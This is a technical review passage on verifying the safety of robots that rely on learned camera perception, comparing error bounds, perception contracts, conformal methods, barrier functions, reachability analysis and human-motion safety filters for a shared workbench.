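Suppose engineers know the network's error at a set of training positions. If the error can't change too quickly from one position to the next, it can't be much larger in between. Chou, Ozay and Berenson make this precise in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022). In simplified form, the perception error ε at any state x in a given region satisfies

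ε(x) ≤ L r + max eᵢ

where the eᵢ are the errors at the training points in that region, and r is the largest distance from any state in the region to the nearest training point. L, the Lipschitz constant, limits how much the error can change per unit of distance. If the largest local training error is 1 cm, no position is more than 5 cm from a training point, and the error changes by at most 0.3 cm per centimetre, the bound is 2.5 cm.

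This is a worst-case bound if L is correct. For a real camera, engineers have to estimate L from data, and the estimate can be too low. Lighting, clothing and background also affect the image, so the training data must cover their variations or the engineers must hold them fixed. Chou's demonstrations were in simulation, where these factors can be controlled.

### Proved bounds for known objects

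If the robot is looking at a rigid object of known shape, geometry determines what the image should be. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, use this to estimate a camera's own pose, meaning its position and orientation, relative to a flat sign. From the sign's shape and the camera's focal length, their program calculates which pixels the sign covers at any given pose. They train a network to do the reverse and test it on a grid of poses 50 mm and 5° apart. The resulting bound resembles Chou's:

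error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ how fast the network's output changes with the image. For a slow-vehicle warning sign, the grid had 1.58 million poses, the largest error was 375.4 mm, and no two grid poses gave the same image. The bound on position is therefore

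50 × (0.165 + 1) + 375.4 ≈ 434 mm

and the bound on orientation is 21.8°. For a scale model of runway markings, the bounds are 2,033 mm and 31.5°.

These are large errors for a camera at most 1.5 m in front of the sign. If the position uncertainty were 434 mm instead of 20 mm, the protective separation distance that Zhang and colleagues calculated would rise from 0.35 m to 0.76 m. A standard geometric method had a median error of 3.7 mm on the same task, compared with 57 mm for the certified network. However, it gave no usable pose for about one image in six, and its orientation estimates were off by up to 66°, compared with at most 11.5° for the network.

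The evidence for the bound is weaker than "certified" implies. All 500,000 synthetic test poses stayed within it, but the team drew them from the same grid it had used to find the largest error, so none could have exceeded the bound. The proof also needs a finite L₁, which the team sets to 1. Strictly speaking, no finite L₁ exists, because an arbitrarily small movement can flip a whole pixel in a black-and-white image. A revised argument might repair this, but the stated bound lacks a complete proof for poses between the grid points. With a real camera, the team recorded 1,320 frames of the runway markings among other objects. It shows 12 of these frames, all with errors within the bound.

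The method doesn't carry over to people. A sign is flat and rigid, so six numbers describe the camera's pose relative to it. Describing the positions of the worker's 13 joints in the workbench system takes 39 numbers, and a grid with only two values for each would have about 550 billion points, even ignoring clothing. At the workbench, the method could establish where the camera is relative to a marker on the bench, but not where the worker is.

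### Perception contracts

A single bound for the whole workspace is often stricter than necessary, because an error that is dangerous close to the worker can be harmless further away. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has developed perception contracts, which set the maximum error allowed in each region of the state space. A contract for a workbench might allow 15 cm of error when the hand is more than a metre from the gripper, and 2 cm when it is closer than 50 cm.

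Formally, a contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs. It has to meet two conditions on a set R of safe states:

- Conformance: for every state in R, and every environment that the contract covers, such as every level of fog, the network's output lies in M(x).
- Correctness: whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, the next state is again in R.

Engineers can prove correctness because it depends only on the controller and how the robot moves. Conformance depends on the network, so engineers have to test it on data.

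The definition looks circular because the contract has to hold in every state the robot can reach, and those states depend on the perception errors. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which applies the method to camera-based automatic landing, starts from a very crude outer estimate of the reachable states. A contract that holds throughout that estimate can then support a proof of much stronger requirements.

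A running robot has the network's output but not the true state, so it needs the contract in reverse, which gives a set of states that could have produced that output. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a small network to supply such sets for a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad. The perception system was a standard routine that locates a printed marker, and most of its error came from a time lag between the camera and the motion-capture system that tracked the drone. For each estimate, the network returned an ellipsoid intended to contain the pad's true position. The drone landed only if the ellipsoid fitted into a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high, and otherwise flew to a new position to measure again. It landed safely in all ten trials, but failed in nine out of ten when the team used tiny ellipsoids that made it accept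 every measurement.

Sun and colleagues report that the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements. The exact figure is doubtful because the test flight had only about 300 measurements, and a single miss in 300 would be 0.33%. Changing one software setting undermined the contract. When the team let the camera images lag further behind without retraining the network, the miss rate rose to 11.05%.

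In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used reversed contracts to correct the perception of a simulated car with cruise control. One network finds the car ahead and another finds the lane. A third, trained on pairs of perception outputs and true states, returns a set of states that could have produced the current output. The controller then acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe as long as the set always contains the true state.

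On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The team ran 54 scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but in only nine, all under clear skies, with the networks alone. In the other 45, it crashed or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the drive by 2.8% on average. In the remaining 12, the team found that the set had missed the true state.

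Nine of those 12 failures involved the same controller, while another controller was safe in all 18 of its corrected scenarios. How much harm a perception error does therefore depends heavily on the controller. The correction also cannot be applied when the detector gives no distance estimate, as in one of the bad-weather scenes, where it does not find the car ahead.

### Conformal bounds on positions and detections

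Contracts learned from data come without a reliable estimate of how often they fail. Conformal prediction can provide one. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calibrate a separate error bound for each region of the state space. The main test is Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from an image, and the bounds should hold for all 90 steps of a run with 95% probability.

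A separate bound for each step would have to fail with a probability of at most 0.05/90. That requires at least 1,799 calibration runs, and the team had 1,500, so they divided the track into two to seven regions and allotted part of the allowed 5% failure probability to each. The bounds held in 94.7% to 96.1% of the 2,000 test runs, depending on the version. With seven regions, the reachable sets were on average about 0.05 wide, on a track 1.8 units long, and 21% smaller than with the best method that varies the bound over time. However, the seven-region version took 256 hours to compute, against 48 for the time-based one, because the software has to follow both possibilities when a reachable set straddles two regions.

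The network was trained on sharp images, and the team blurred the calibration and test images in the same way. The result shows that conformal prediction can correctly measure how inaccurate a network is under known conditions, but it does not show that the bounds would hold under an unexpected blur. The team also tested a simulated racing car that steers by laser scanner, where most of the error occurred near a corner. In both tests, the network estimated the vehicle's own position.

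Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, deal with detections, so their method can address missed people as well as misplaced ones. An object detector proposes many boxes in an image, each with a confidence score, and discards those below a threshold. The method first calibrates the threshold, and then a margin around the boxes that remain. (It calibrates the labels too.)

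For example, the method might use 1,000 calibration images and count an image as a failure if the detector keeps fewer boxes than there are people. To hold the expected failure rate at 1%, it lowers the threshold until the number of failures plus one, divided by 1,001, is at most 0.01. That permits nine failures. The one is added in case the new image also fails. The method then enlarges all boxes by the same number of pixels until they cover the people in all but a chosen share of images. That share must be at least 1.1% here to allow for failures in the first step. At the workbench, a margin of ten pixels is about 2 cm sideways at a distance of 1.5 m.

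The method counts boxes without checking where they are. If the network misses the worker and draws a box around a trolley, the count is still correct, and the margin would have to stretch from the trolley to the worker. The method also doesn't limit how often the network detects people who are not there, since a lower threshold never counts as a failure. It can recover only boxes that the detector proposed with a low score. Andéol and colleagues assume at least one proposed box per image, or in a stricter version at least one per object, and a worker for whom the network proposes nothing can break that assumption. They also assume that images are independent, but successive video frames are not.

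Even so, this method applies directly to people, as does the system of Thumm and colleagues, which calibrates joint positions. The bounds from Chou, Santa Cruz, Mitra, Geng and their colleagues apply instead to the position of the robot, its camera, a landing pad, a lane or another car.

### Inputs unlike the data

Conformal bounds and learned contracts no longer apply when a camera input is out of distribution, so the robot needs indirect signs of such inputs. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* lists redundancy, domain knowledge and consistency over time as sources of such signs. At the workbench, a second sensor might disagree with the camera, or the network might report a wrist inside the table or stop detecting the worker from one frame to the next.

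Other detectors compute an uncertainty score from the network itself. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained from different random starting parameters. If they disagree about an input, the score is high. Using five networks takes five times the computation, and all five can still make the same mistake. SCOD takes less computation and works with a single trained network. It stores a summary of how sensitive the network's output was to its parameters on the training data, and gives a high score to inputs for which the pattern of sensitivity is different.

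*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) turns an uncertainty score into a safety margin. On familiar calibration data, the method divides each error by the uncertainty score for the same input and keeps the largest ratio. While the robot is running, the method multiplies this ratio by the current score to get the assumed error, and a control barrier function makes the robot more cautious as the assumed error grows. In one experiment, the assumed distance error was about 16 cm for a typical familiar input and 40 cm for a typical unfamiliar one.

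That experiment used a simulated racing car with a laser scanner. The network was trained on round obstacles up to 0.5 m in radius, and was then tested on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. Each safety filter completed 1,000 runs with the new shapes.

| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
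| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with a deep ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

With a simulated four-legged robot that used a camera in dense fog, collisions fell from 97% to 0% in 100 trials.

The margins were not valid error bounds, however. With SCOD, the true distance was within the margin only 20.58% of the time. The car still avoided collisions, but the test had one stationary obstacle, and the filter was given its size. With the ensemble, the true distance was within the margin 70.27% of the time, and the car got stuck in two thirds of its runs.

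Yun and Azizan also removed calibration cases with unusual scores, because a few inputs with a low score and a sizeable error had inflated the ratio. When they kept those cases, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%. But a low score with a sizeable error is a sign that the detector missed something, so removing these cases made the method practical by discarding evidence of its most dangerous failures. Yun and Azizan acknowledge that safety depends on how reliably the detector recognises new inputs. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar input at random, SCOD gave the unfamiliar one the higher score 95.6% of the time.

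The out-of-distribution detector's misses become part of the robot's failure probability. Suppose one workbench image in 1,000 is out of distribution and the detector catches 95% of those. At 25 images a second, 90 such images arrive every hour, and the detector misses four or five. Engineers can make it more sensitive, but if it then flags even 1% of ordinary images, it raises about 900 false alarms an hour. The 95% is also hard to measure, because engineers need a sample of out-of-distribution images, and a collection of images showing gloves, fog and low sun leaves out whatever they did not think of.

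## How does a perception error pass through planning and control?

Once engineers have a correct bound on the camera's error, they must still prove that the robot stays safe when its controller acts on estimates that are wrong by up to that amount. In the simplest case, the proof requires only school physics.

### Braking before a wall

A robot drives straight towards a wall. It can brake at 2 m/s² and must stop at least 0.2 m short. From speed v it needs v²/4 metres to stop, so at distance d it is safe as long as

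h = d − 0.2 − v²/4 ≥ 0, which means v ≤ 2√(d − 0.2)

If the camera's distance estimate d̂ can be wrong by up to 0.3 m, the wall may be 0.3 m closer than measured, so the limit becomes v ≤ 2√(d̂ − 0.5).

| Measured distance | Allowed speed if the measurement is exact | Allowed speed with an error of up to 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 2.68 m/s | 2.45 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 1.26 m/s | 0.63 m/s |

Allowing for the same error reduces the robot's speed by 9% at a measured distance of 2.0 m and by half at 0.6 m. At 0.5 m the robot has to stand still, although the wall could be 0.8 m away. If the robot ignores the error and the camera always reads 0.3 m too far, the robot hits the wall at 0.63 m/s.

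An error in the measured speed has the opposite pattern. A 0.1 m/s error adds 12.5 cm to the stopping distance at 2.45 m/s, but only 3.4 cm at 0.63 m/s. A single safety margin for all situations is therefore either too small in some or larger than necessary in others.

The proof assumes that the error stays within 0.3 m until the robot has stopped, and that the wall doesn't move. Researchers have extended the argument to cars, drones and aircraft, where the worst combination of errors is much harder to find.

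### Measurement-robust barrier functions

The ordinary barrier condition, ḣ ≥ −α(h), assumes that the controller has the true state. Sarah Dean and colleagues proposed a measurement-robust version in 2021. It requires the condition to hold for every state within the error bound ε of the estimate x̂. A filter can't check infinitely many states before each command, so it checks only the estimate and subtracts a correction:

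ḣ(x̂, u) − ε (L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

L₁ and L₂ limit how quickly the terms of the condition can change as the state changes. L₁ applies to the terms that do not depend on the command u, and L₂ applies to the terms that multiply u.

In the earlier workbench example, the hand was 40 cm from the gripper, but the camera measured 50 cm, and the filter allowed 0.4 m/s, twice the safe speed. In that example, L₁ is 2 and L₂ is 0. With ε = 10 cm, the condition becomes −v − 0.2 ≥ −0.4, so the filter allows 0.2 m/s, the correct limit.

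L₂ matters when the effect of a command depends on where the robot is. Suppose a mobile robot stands 20 cm from a post and its position error can be 30 cm. It can't tell which side the post is on, so any direction of retreat might be wrong, and driving faster makes a wrong choice worse. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, note that a measurement-robust barrier function may not exist if the error bound is too large. They describe two successors from 2025, one that needs no fixed error bound in advance and one that adapts while the robot is running. They still consider it difficult to construct a valid function and ensure that a permitted command always exists.

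*Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates* (Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2022) defines the barrier function directly on laser scanner readings instead of on a position estimate. It treats the robot as unsafe when the shortest reading falls below a chosen distance. Like a factory's safety scanner, the system doesn't have to recognise what is in front of it. A mobile robot using a learned barrier function of this kind crossed environments it had not been trained on without a collision. However, the theory leaves out sensor noise, and the learned function meets the barrier conditions only with high probability.

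### Tubes around a planned path

A barrier filter checks one command at a time, but a planner must check in advance that a whole path is safe. Researchers therefore calculate a tube, a region around the path that the robot will not leave despite its errors.

With learned perception, this calculation looks circular. Perception errors push the robot off its path and away from the training data, where the errors are larger and push it further still. In 2020, Dean and colleagues showed for linear systems that the errors stay bounded if the controller is not too sensitive to them. In simplified form, let the error be at most ε₀ + Lr at distance r from the training data, and let the controller turn each centimetre of error into at most γ centimetres of deviation. For a path that runs along the training data,

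r ≤ γ(ε₀ + Lr), and therefore r ≤ γε₀ / (1 − γL), provided that γL < 1

Suppose the perception error is 2 cm at the data and grows by 0.3 cm for each centimetre of distance from the data, so L = 0.3. A controller with γ = 2 keeps the robot within 10 cm of its path. With γ = 4, γL is 1.2 and the argument gives no bound. A more aggressive controller can therefore invalidate the proof even with the same camera and network.

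Chou, Ozay and Berenson extended this approach to nonlinear robots in 2022, using the error bound near training data described above. Their tool is contraction theory. A controller is contracting if any two trajectories that it steers approach each other at some rate λ. If errors push the robot off course at no more than w metres per second, its distance R from the plan satisfies

Ṙ ≤ −λR + w

In that case, a robot that starts on the plan stays within w/λ of it. With λ = 2 per second and w = 0.1 m/s, the tube around the plan has a radius of 5 cm.

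The method uses contraction in both the observer and the controller. The observer merges successive camera estimates into a running estimate of the state, which contracts towards the true state. The controller makes the robot's motion contract towards the plan, and the observer's remaining error is one of the disturbances pushing the robot off course. A planner then searches for a path whose tube avoids the obstacles and stays near the training data. The demonstrations were simulations of a car, a drone and a robot arm.

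### Planning for a better view

Camera errors depend on where the robot is, so a good plan can reduce them. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) optimises the path and the feedback controller together, which steers the robot toward places where its images are informative.

In one test, a simulated car crosses a parking lot under an overhead camera, and a nearly opaque patch hides the middle of the lot. A large pre-trained vision network turns each image into features, and a smaller network compresses these into three numbers. The team trains the smaller network to make these numbers match a linear function of the car's state as closely as possible. It then fits a polynomial b(x) that lies above almost all of the remaining errors, and b is large under the patch.

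The controller adds a correction to each planned command, based on how far all the observations so far have differed from what the plan predicted. To choose the corrections, Leeman and colleagues use system level synthesis. The optimiser directly chooses how strongly each possible disturbance may affect each later state and command, and then works out the controller that produces those effects. This makes the worst case a plain sum. In simplified form, every constraint at step k becomes

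c·z_k + Σⱼ ( ‖c·Φʷ_kj‖₁ σⱼ + ‖c·Φᵉ_kj‖₁ b(zⱼ) ) ≤ limit

Here z_k is the planned state and c selects the constrained quantity, such as the car's position relative to an obstacle. Φʷ_kj and Φᵉ_kj are the effects at step k of a motion disturbance and a perception error at step j. The disturbance has maximum size σⱼ, the perception error has maximum size b(zⱼ), and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. If the plan passes a parked car at 40 cm and the sum is 35 cm, the plan is acceptable. A path under the patch has a larger b(zⱼ), which leaves no spare clearance, so the optimiser chooses a path around the patch.

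The table compares the method with two alternatives. One plans its path as if observations were perfect and calculates the tube afterwards. The other plans for good views but leaves no safety margin. Each percentage is the share of 750 simulated runs that violated a constraint.

| Simulated test | Sensor | VISION-SLS | Path planned as if observations were perfect | No safety margin | Time to compute the plan | Length of the motion |
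|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a light and dark area | Noisy position | 0% | 9.9% | 12.3% | 1.2 s | 4 s |
| Car in a parking lot | Overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% | 3.6 s | 4.5 s |
| Quadrotor among obstacles | Onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% | 5.6 s | 5.3 s |
| Humanoid doing a backflip | Joint angles and body pose | 0% | 0% | 98% | 3.2 hours | 0.6 s |

Most of the improvement came from the safety margins. Seeking better views reduced violations in two of the four tests. The humanoid test used no camera and modelled only the airborne part of the backflip.

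The 1.6% for the car is about 12 runs out of 750. The theorem rules out any violation if its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption failed in those runs. The error bound may have failed, since it covered only 99% of randomly chosen test states. If misses were independent, about a quarter of all 30-step runs would contain at least one. The software also leaves out the error from approximating curved motion by straight lines, which the theorem includes. Leeman and colleagues justify the omission by saying that no violations occurred in their tests, but some of the car's runs did have violations.

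The team also drove a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, through an office using its onboard camera. It avoided the furniture in all three runs. Computing a plan for about 12 seconds of driving took 5.8 seconds. That delay is acceptable around stationary furniture, but a worker's hand can cross the whole bench in that time.

### Errors as an opponent

VISION-SLS designs a new controller, whereas RoVer-CoRe, by Lin and colleagues, checks an existing one. RoVer-CoRe uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game between the controller and an opponent. In the standard version, the controller chooses commands and the opponent chooses disturbances such as gusts of wind. This version assumes that the controller has the true state, so it can't handle perception errors directly.

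Lin and colleagues get around this by fixing the controller. If the controller π receives the true state x plus an error e, the whole loop becomes

ẋ = f(x, π(x + e), d)

The controller is now fixed, and the opponent picks both the disturbance d and the error e at every moment, within their bounds. The program then works backwards in time on a grid of states. For each state, it calculates V, the smallest safety margin that the opponent can force before the time limit. If V is positive, no sequence of permitted errors can cause a failure from that state.

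In the first test, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and steers using a wing-mounted camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 10 m from the centreline. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator, then looked for the largest share of those errors that the proof could cover. Starting on the centreline, the aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds if the errors stayed within a bound that covers 99.68% of the test data. The proof does not cover the other 0.32%, about one in 310.

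At 99.7% coverage, the proof failed for the original controller but succeeded for controllers with different settings. The worst-case trajectories show why some controllers failed. A controller that reacts too strongly to the estimated position overcorrects and steers the aircraft off the runway. One that reacts too strongly to the estimated heading can let the aircraft drift off the runway while the estimates put it in line with the centreline. Each calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor, so engineers can compare many settings.

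The second test simulates a lunar rover driving at night. Its position error grows by up to 10 cm per second in each direction while its headlights are off, and turning them on resets the error to zero. RoVer-CoRe calculated how long the rover could safely leave the headlights off. When the controller was a neural network, bounding its output took about 30 minutes and the reachability calculation took another 20 seconds.

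For comparison, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each state on the grid, with random errors. The simulations missed many states from which a collision was possible. Random errors tend to cancel out over several steps, but the worst case may be a network that is wrong in the same direction every time. A reflective glove at the workbench could cause that kind of error.

The computation required grows steeply with the number of variables. The rover's grid had 100 points in each of four dimensions, or 100 million in total. As with certified pose estimation, a grid that covers a worker's joints would be far too large.

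### From a calibrated bound to a safe run

Conformal prediction can supply the error bound for a reachability proof. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) shows how to do this by calibrating on whole runs.

One method uses 500 runs in which both the true state and the estimate are known, and records the largest error in each. For a failure probability of 5%, the error bound is the 476th smallest of these values. A new run then stays within the bound at every sampling time with a probability of at least 95%, even though successive errors within a run depend on each other. A limit on how fast the error can grow extends the bound to the moments between samples. The method then enlarges every obstacle by the resulting bound and uses reachability to compute a barrier function for the estimated state. Whenever the error bound holds, the robot's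 true position is safe too, so the whole run is safe with a probability of at least 95%.

The demonstration simulated a point moving between circular obstacles, with noisy position readings in place of a camera. The error bound was 0.074, and the obstacles had a radius of 2. The calibration runs must come from the same closed loop as the new run, including the safety filter, but the filter depends on the error bound. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore repeat the calibration until the bound settles. In their example, the motor commands cancel out of the error, so the filter made no difference, but it could with a real camera.

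Each run lasts five seconds, so a 5% failure probability per run allows an average of 36 failures over the 720 runs in an hour.

### Replacing the camera with an image model

The methods above start from a bound on the perception error. Another approach models the camera to avoid needing such a bound. A neural network learns to generate the image that the camera would take in each state, and verification software then analyses this network, the perception network, the controller and the vehicle as one system.

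Sydney Katz and colleagues did this in 2022 for an aircraft taxiing system, often called TaxiNet after its perception network. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how the team replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from the originals. The images were greyscale and only 8 × 16 pixels. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's position and heading, plus two random numbers representing everything else that might vary. The team then divided the possible starting states into a 128 × 128 grid of cells and analysed the cells with standard verification software.

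Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, simplify the problem by not modelling images. They divide the aircraft's situation into 15 states (five positions by three headings) and use a simulated TurtleBot in place of the aircraft. Conformal prediction turns the perception network's output into a set of states that should contain the true one with, for example, 95% probability. A shield, which is a safety filter for discrete actions, then permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. To estimate the overall risk, the team counts how often each true state led to each set, then uses a program to calculate probabilities over up to 30 steps from these frequencies.

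The shield generally made failures less likely than an ordinary shield, which uses only the network's single best guess. But larger sets leave fewer actions that are acceptable in every state they contain, and sometimes none. At 95% coverage the aircraft rarely ran out of acceptable actions, and it completed more missions than with the ordinary shield. At higher coverage it ran out so often that it completed fewer.

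The paper's theorem covers only a robot that always perceives its state correctly and never gets stuck, so despite the title, the paper proves no safety guarantee for imperfect perception. If the shield permits only actions with a risk of at most λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With the strictest setting tested, λ = 0.1, this bound is 96% after 30 steps, so it is of little use for a run that long. Scarbro and colleagues leave imperfect perception to future work because their calibration images come from randomly chosen positions, while a shielded robot visits some positions more than others.

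The random inputs of a GAN image model make verification difficult because they have no physical meaning, and the software has to allow for every value they can take, including those that produce images no camera would capture. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove these inputs so that each state produces exactly one image. They also train the model so that the controller responds to generated images as it would to the originals. In a task where a car must brake for an obstacle, and in three standard control tasks, the resulting bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. For the braking task with four uncertain quantities, the program could determine whether 44% of the starting states were safe in 800 seconds.

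A model with one image per state can't represent changes in lighting. Akinwande and colleagues therefore restore variation through inputs that represent physical conditions such as brightness. Their verifier first simulates many runs to look for collisions. For the remaining cells, it calculates which states the car could reach and, working backwards, which states could still lead to a crash.

They tested it on a simulated car travelling at up to 30 m/s and up to 60 m from a stationary obstacle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. The table includes results from an earlier verifier by Feiyang Cai and colleagues.

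| Camera model | Verifier | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | New (2026) | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images | New (2026) | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the collisions are unrelated to perception. The car can brake at no more than 7.9 m/s², so no controller could stop it in time from nearly a third of the starting states. Almost all of the undecided colour cells were ones the new verifier had not yet analysed, and the team estimates that a complete analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. For the colour version, the team also replaced the original perception network with a simpler one, which was easier to verify but had more than twice the distance error.

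### If the image model is wrong

A cell that is "proved safe" is safe for every image that the image model can produce. The proof also holds for the original camera if the model can produce every image the camera can, or if any image it can't produce leads to a command that the proof already covers. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for these systems. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera, and Geng and colleagues say that their certificates hold only for the system that includes the image model.

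The measured differences are sizeable. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical images, the colour world model scored 0.823 on new images, and the GAN for grey images scored 0.449. The only complete result in the table is therefore a proof about a camera model that loses much of the scene's structure. In the braking test of Geng and colleagues, the car's path with the image model differed by an average of 4.45% of the state range from its path with the original images, which themselves came from a driving simulator.

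An inaccurate image model can make a dangerous car look safe or a safe car look dangerous. The second mistake is easier to discover because engineers can replay a predicted collision in the simulator or on a test track, whereas a false proof of safety gives them no example to test. Akinwande and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which failures found in an image model also occurred on a real system.

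One way to close the gap would be to bound how much the controller's command can differ between the model's image and the camera's, and treat that difference as a disturbance. In the braking system, the command runs from 0 to 1, and an error of 0.05 changes the deceleration by 0.27 m/s². At full braking from 20 m/s, that adds about 0.9 m to the stopping distance. But someone would have to show that the error stays within 0.05 for every lighting condition and obstacle the car might meet. Using an image model therefore replaces the need for a bound on perception error with the need for a bound on the image model's error.

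### No people in the scene

None of these recent papers describes a test involving people. The obstacles in *VISION-SLS* were parked cars and furniture. Lin and colleagues used a runway and fixed obstacles, Jahanshahi and Chen used circles, and the braking cars approached something stationary. In most cases the sensors estimated the robot's own position, and the planner already had a map of what to avoid.

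At the workbench, the camera has to locate the worker, and the worker moves. The wall example shows how much this changes, even with the same 0.3 m camera error. Suppose that the wall could advance at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed in ISO 13855, until the robot has stopped. The robot takes v/2 seconds to stop, during which the wall covers 0.8v metres, so the condition becomes

v²/4 + 0.8v ≤ d̂ − 0.5

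At a measured distance of 2.0 m, the allowed speed falls from 2.45 to 1.33 m/s. At 0.6 m, it falls from 0.63 to 0.12 m/s.

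## What can be assumed about how a person will move?

Modelling a worker as a wall that advances at 1.6 m/s is crude, because a worker may reach for a part, turn round, stumble or stand still. To check its own motion in advance, the robot needs a rule for which of these movements to allow for. The simplest rule assumes a maximum speed for the person's body. Researchers also use models of what the person is trying to do, and forecasts learned from recordings of people.

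To compare them, suppose that the worker's wrist is 1 m from the gripper, which is moving towards it at 1 m/s and needs 0.3 seconds to stop. If the arm brakes evenly, the gripper travels another 15 cm while stopping. Suppose also that the robot has the wrist's exact position and that the worker ignores the arm.

### A speed limit for the body

With a limit of 1.6 m/s, the wrist stays within 16 cm of its current position for 0.1 seconds and within 48 cm for 0.3 seconds. The arm can therefore stop in time from any distance above 48 + 15 = 63 cm. It may keep moving at 1 m, but at 63 cm it has to start braking, even if the worker's hand is resting on the bench.

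This human occupancy covers every reach in every direction, as long as the worker stays below the speed limit. It requires no data about the worker or the task, and a certifier can compare the limit with a published standard.

SARA shield, the safety filter from Thumm and colleagues, uses occupancies of this kind. It lets the arm take a planned step only if the arm could still brake to a stop afterwards without touching the worker. Otherwise, it carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed this check. The arm brakes along the path it was already following. For each short interval until the arm stops, the filter represents the space that each robot link and human body part could occupy as a capsule (a line segment with a thickness), because a computer can test capsules for overlap very quickly.

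The safety proof uses induction, which works because a previously checked stopping manoeuvre stays valid. Its check covered everywhere the worker could get to before the arm stopped. The proof holds even if the planner is an unverified neural network. One check takes about 0.4 milliseconds, and the team's test arm ran one every 6 milliseconds.

The proof assumes the speed limit, a bounded error and delay in the worker's measured position, and an arm that follows its commands within a known tolerance. In the experiments, a motion-tracking system supplied the position. (In 2026, Thumm and colleagues replaced it with cameras and conformal sets.)

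### Contact below the injury limits

An arm that must never touch anyone while moving spends much of its time waiting. The 2024 framework therefore also accepts a motion if any contact would be too weak to injure. For every link, body part and time interval, one of these conditions has to hold:

- The two cannot touch.
- They can touch, but the body part is free to move away, and the arm's kinetic energy is below the limit for free contact.
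- The arm could clamp the body part, and its energy is below the limit for clamping.

A body part can be clamped between the arm and a fixed object, such as the bench, or between two links of the arm. The program rules out clamping if the body part can't reach the object, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if the link is moving away from the object's surface. It also skips pairs of links that can't close on each other because of how the arm is built. If both hands could end up in the same gap, the program adds their thicknesses and applies the lower of their limits.

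The distinction matters most for tools with edges. The table gives some of the energy limits in joules.

| Body part | Blunt tool, free or clamped | Edged tool, free | Edged tool, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

In one of the team's tests, the arm had an effective mass of 4.3 kg at the contact point. At that mass, an edged tool could hit a free hand at up to 0.42 m/s, but at no more than 0.10 m/s if it might clamp the hand. A program that can't distinguish the two cases has to use the lower speed everywhere.

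Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a bench, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. They then simulated a robot arm moving between two points in the same space and measured how much of its full-speed path it completed with a blunt tool.

| Safety method | Path completed | Proved safe under the same assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% | Yes |
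| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last safe moment, no contact allowed | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by effective mass, person assumed stationary | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The two methods with a 0.25 m/s limit fail the criterion in the last column because even a light arm with a sharp tool can cut skin at that speed. The simulated figures come from people working beside a stationary arm. In a test with a moving arm, SARA shield completed 93.7% of the path, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last safe moment, so its advantage remained when the person was aware of the robot.

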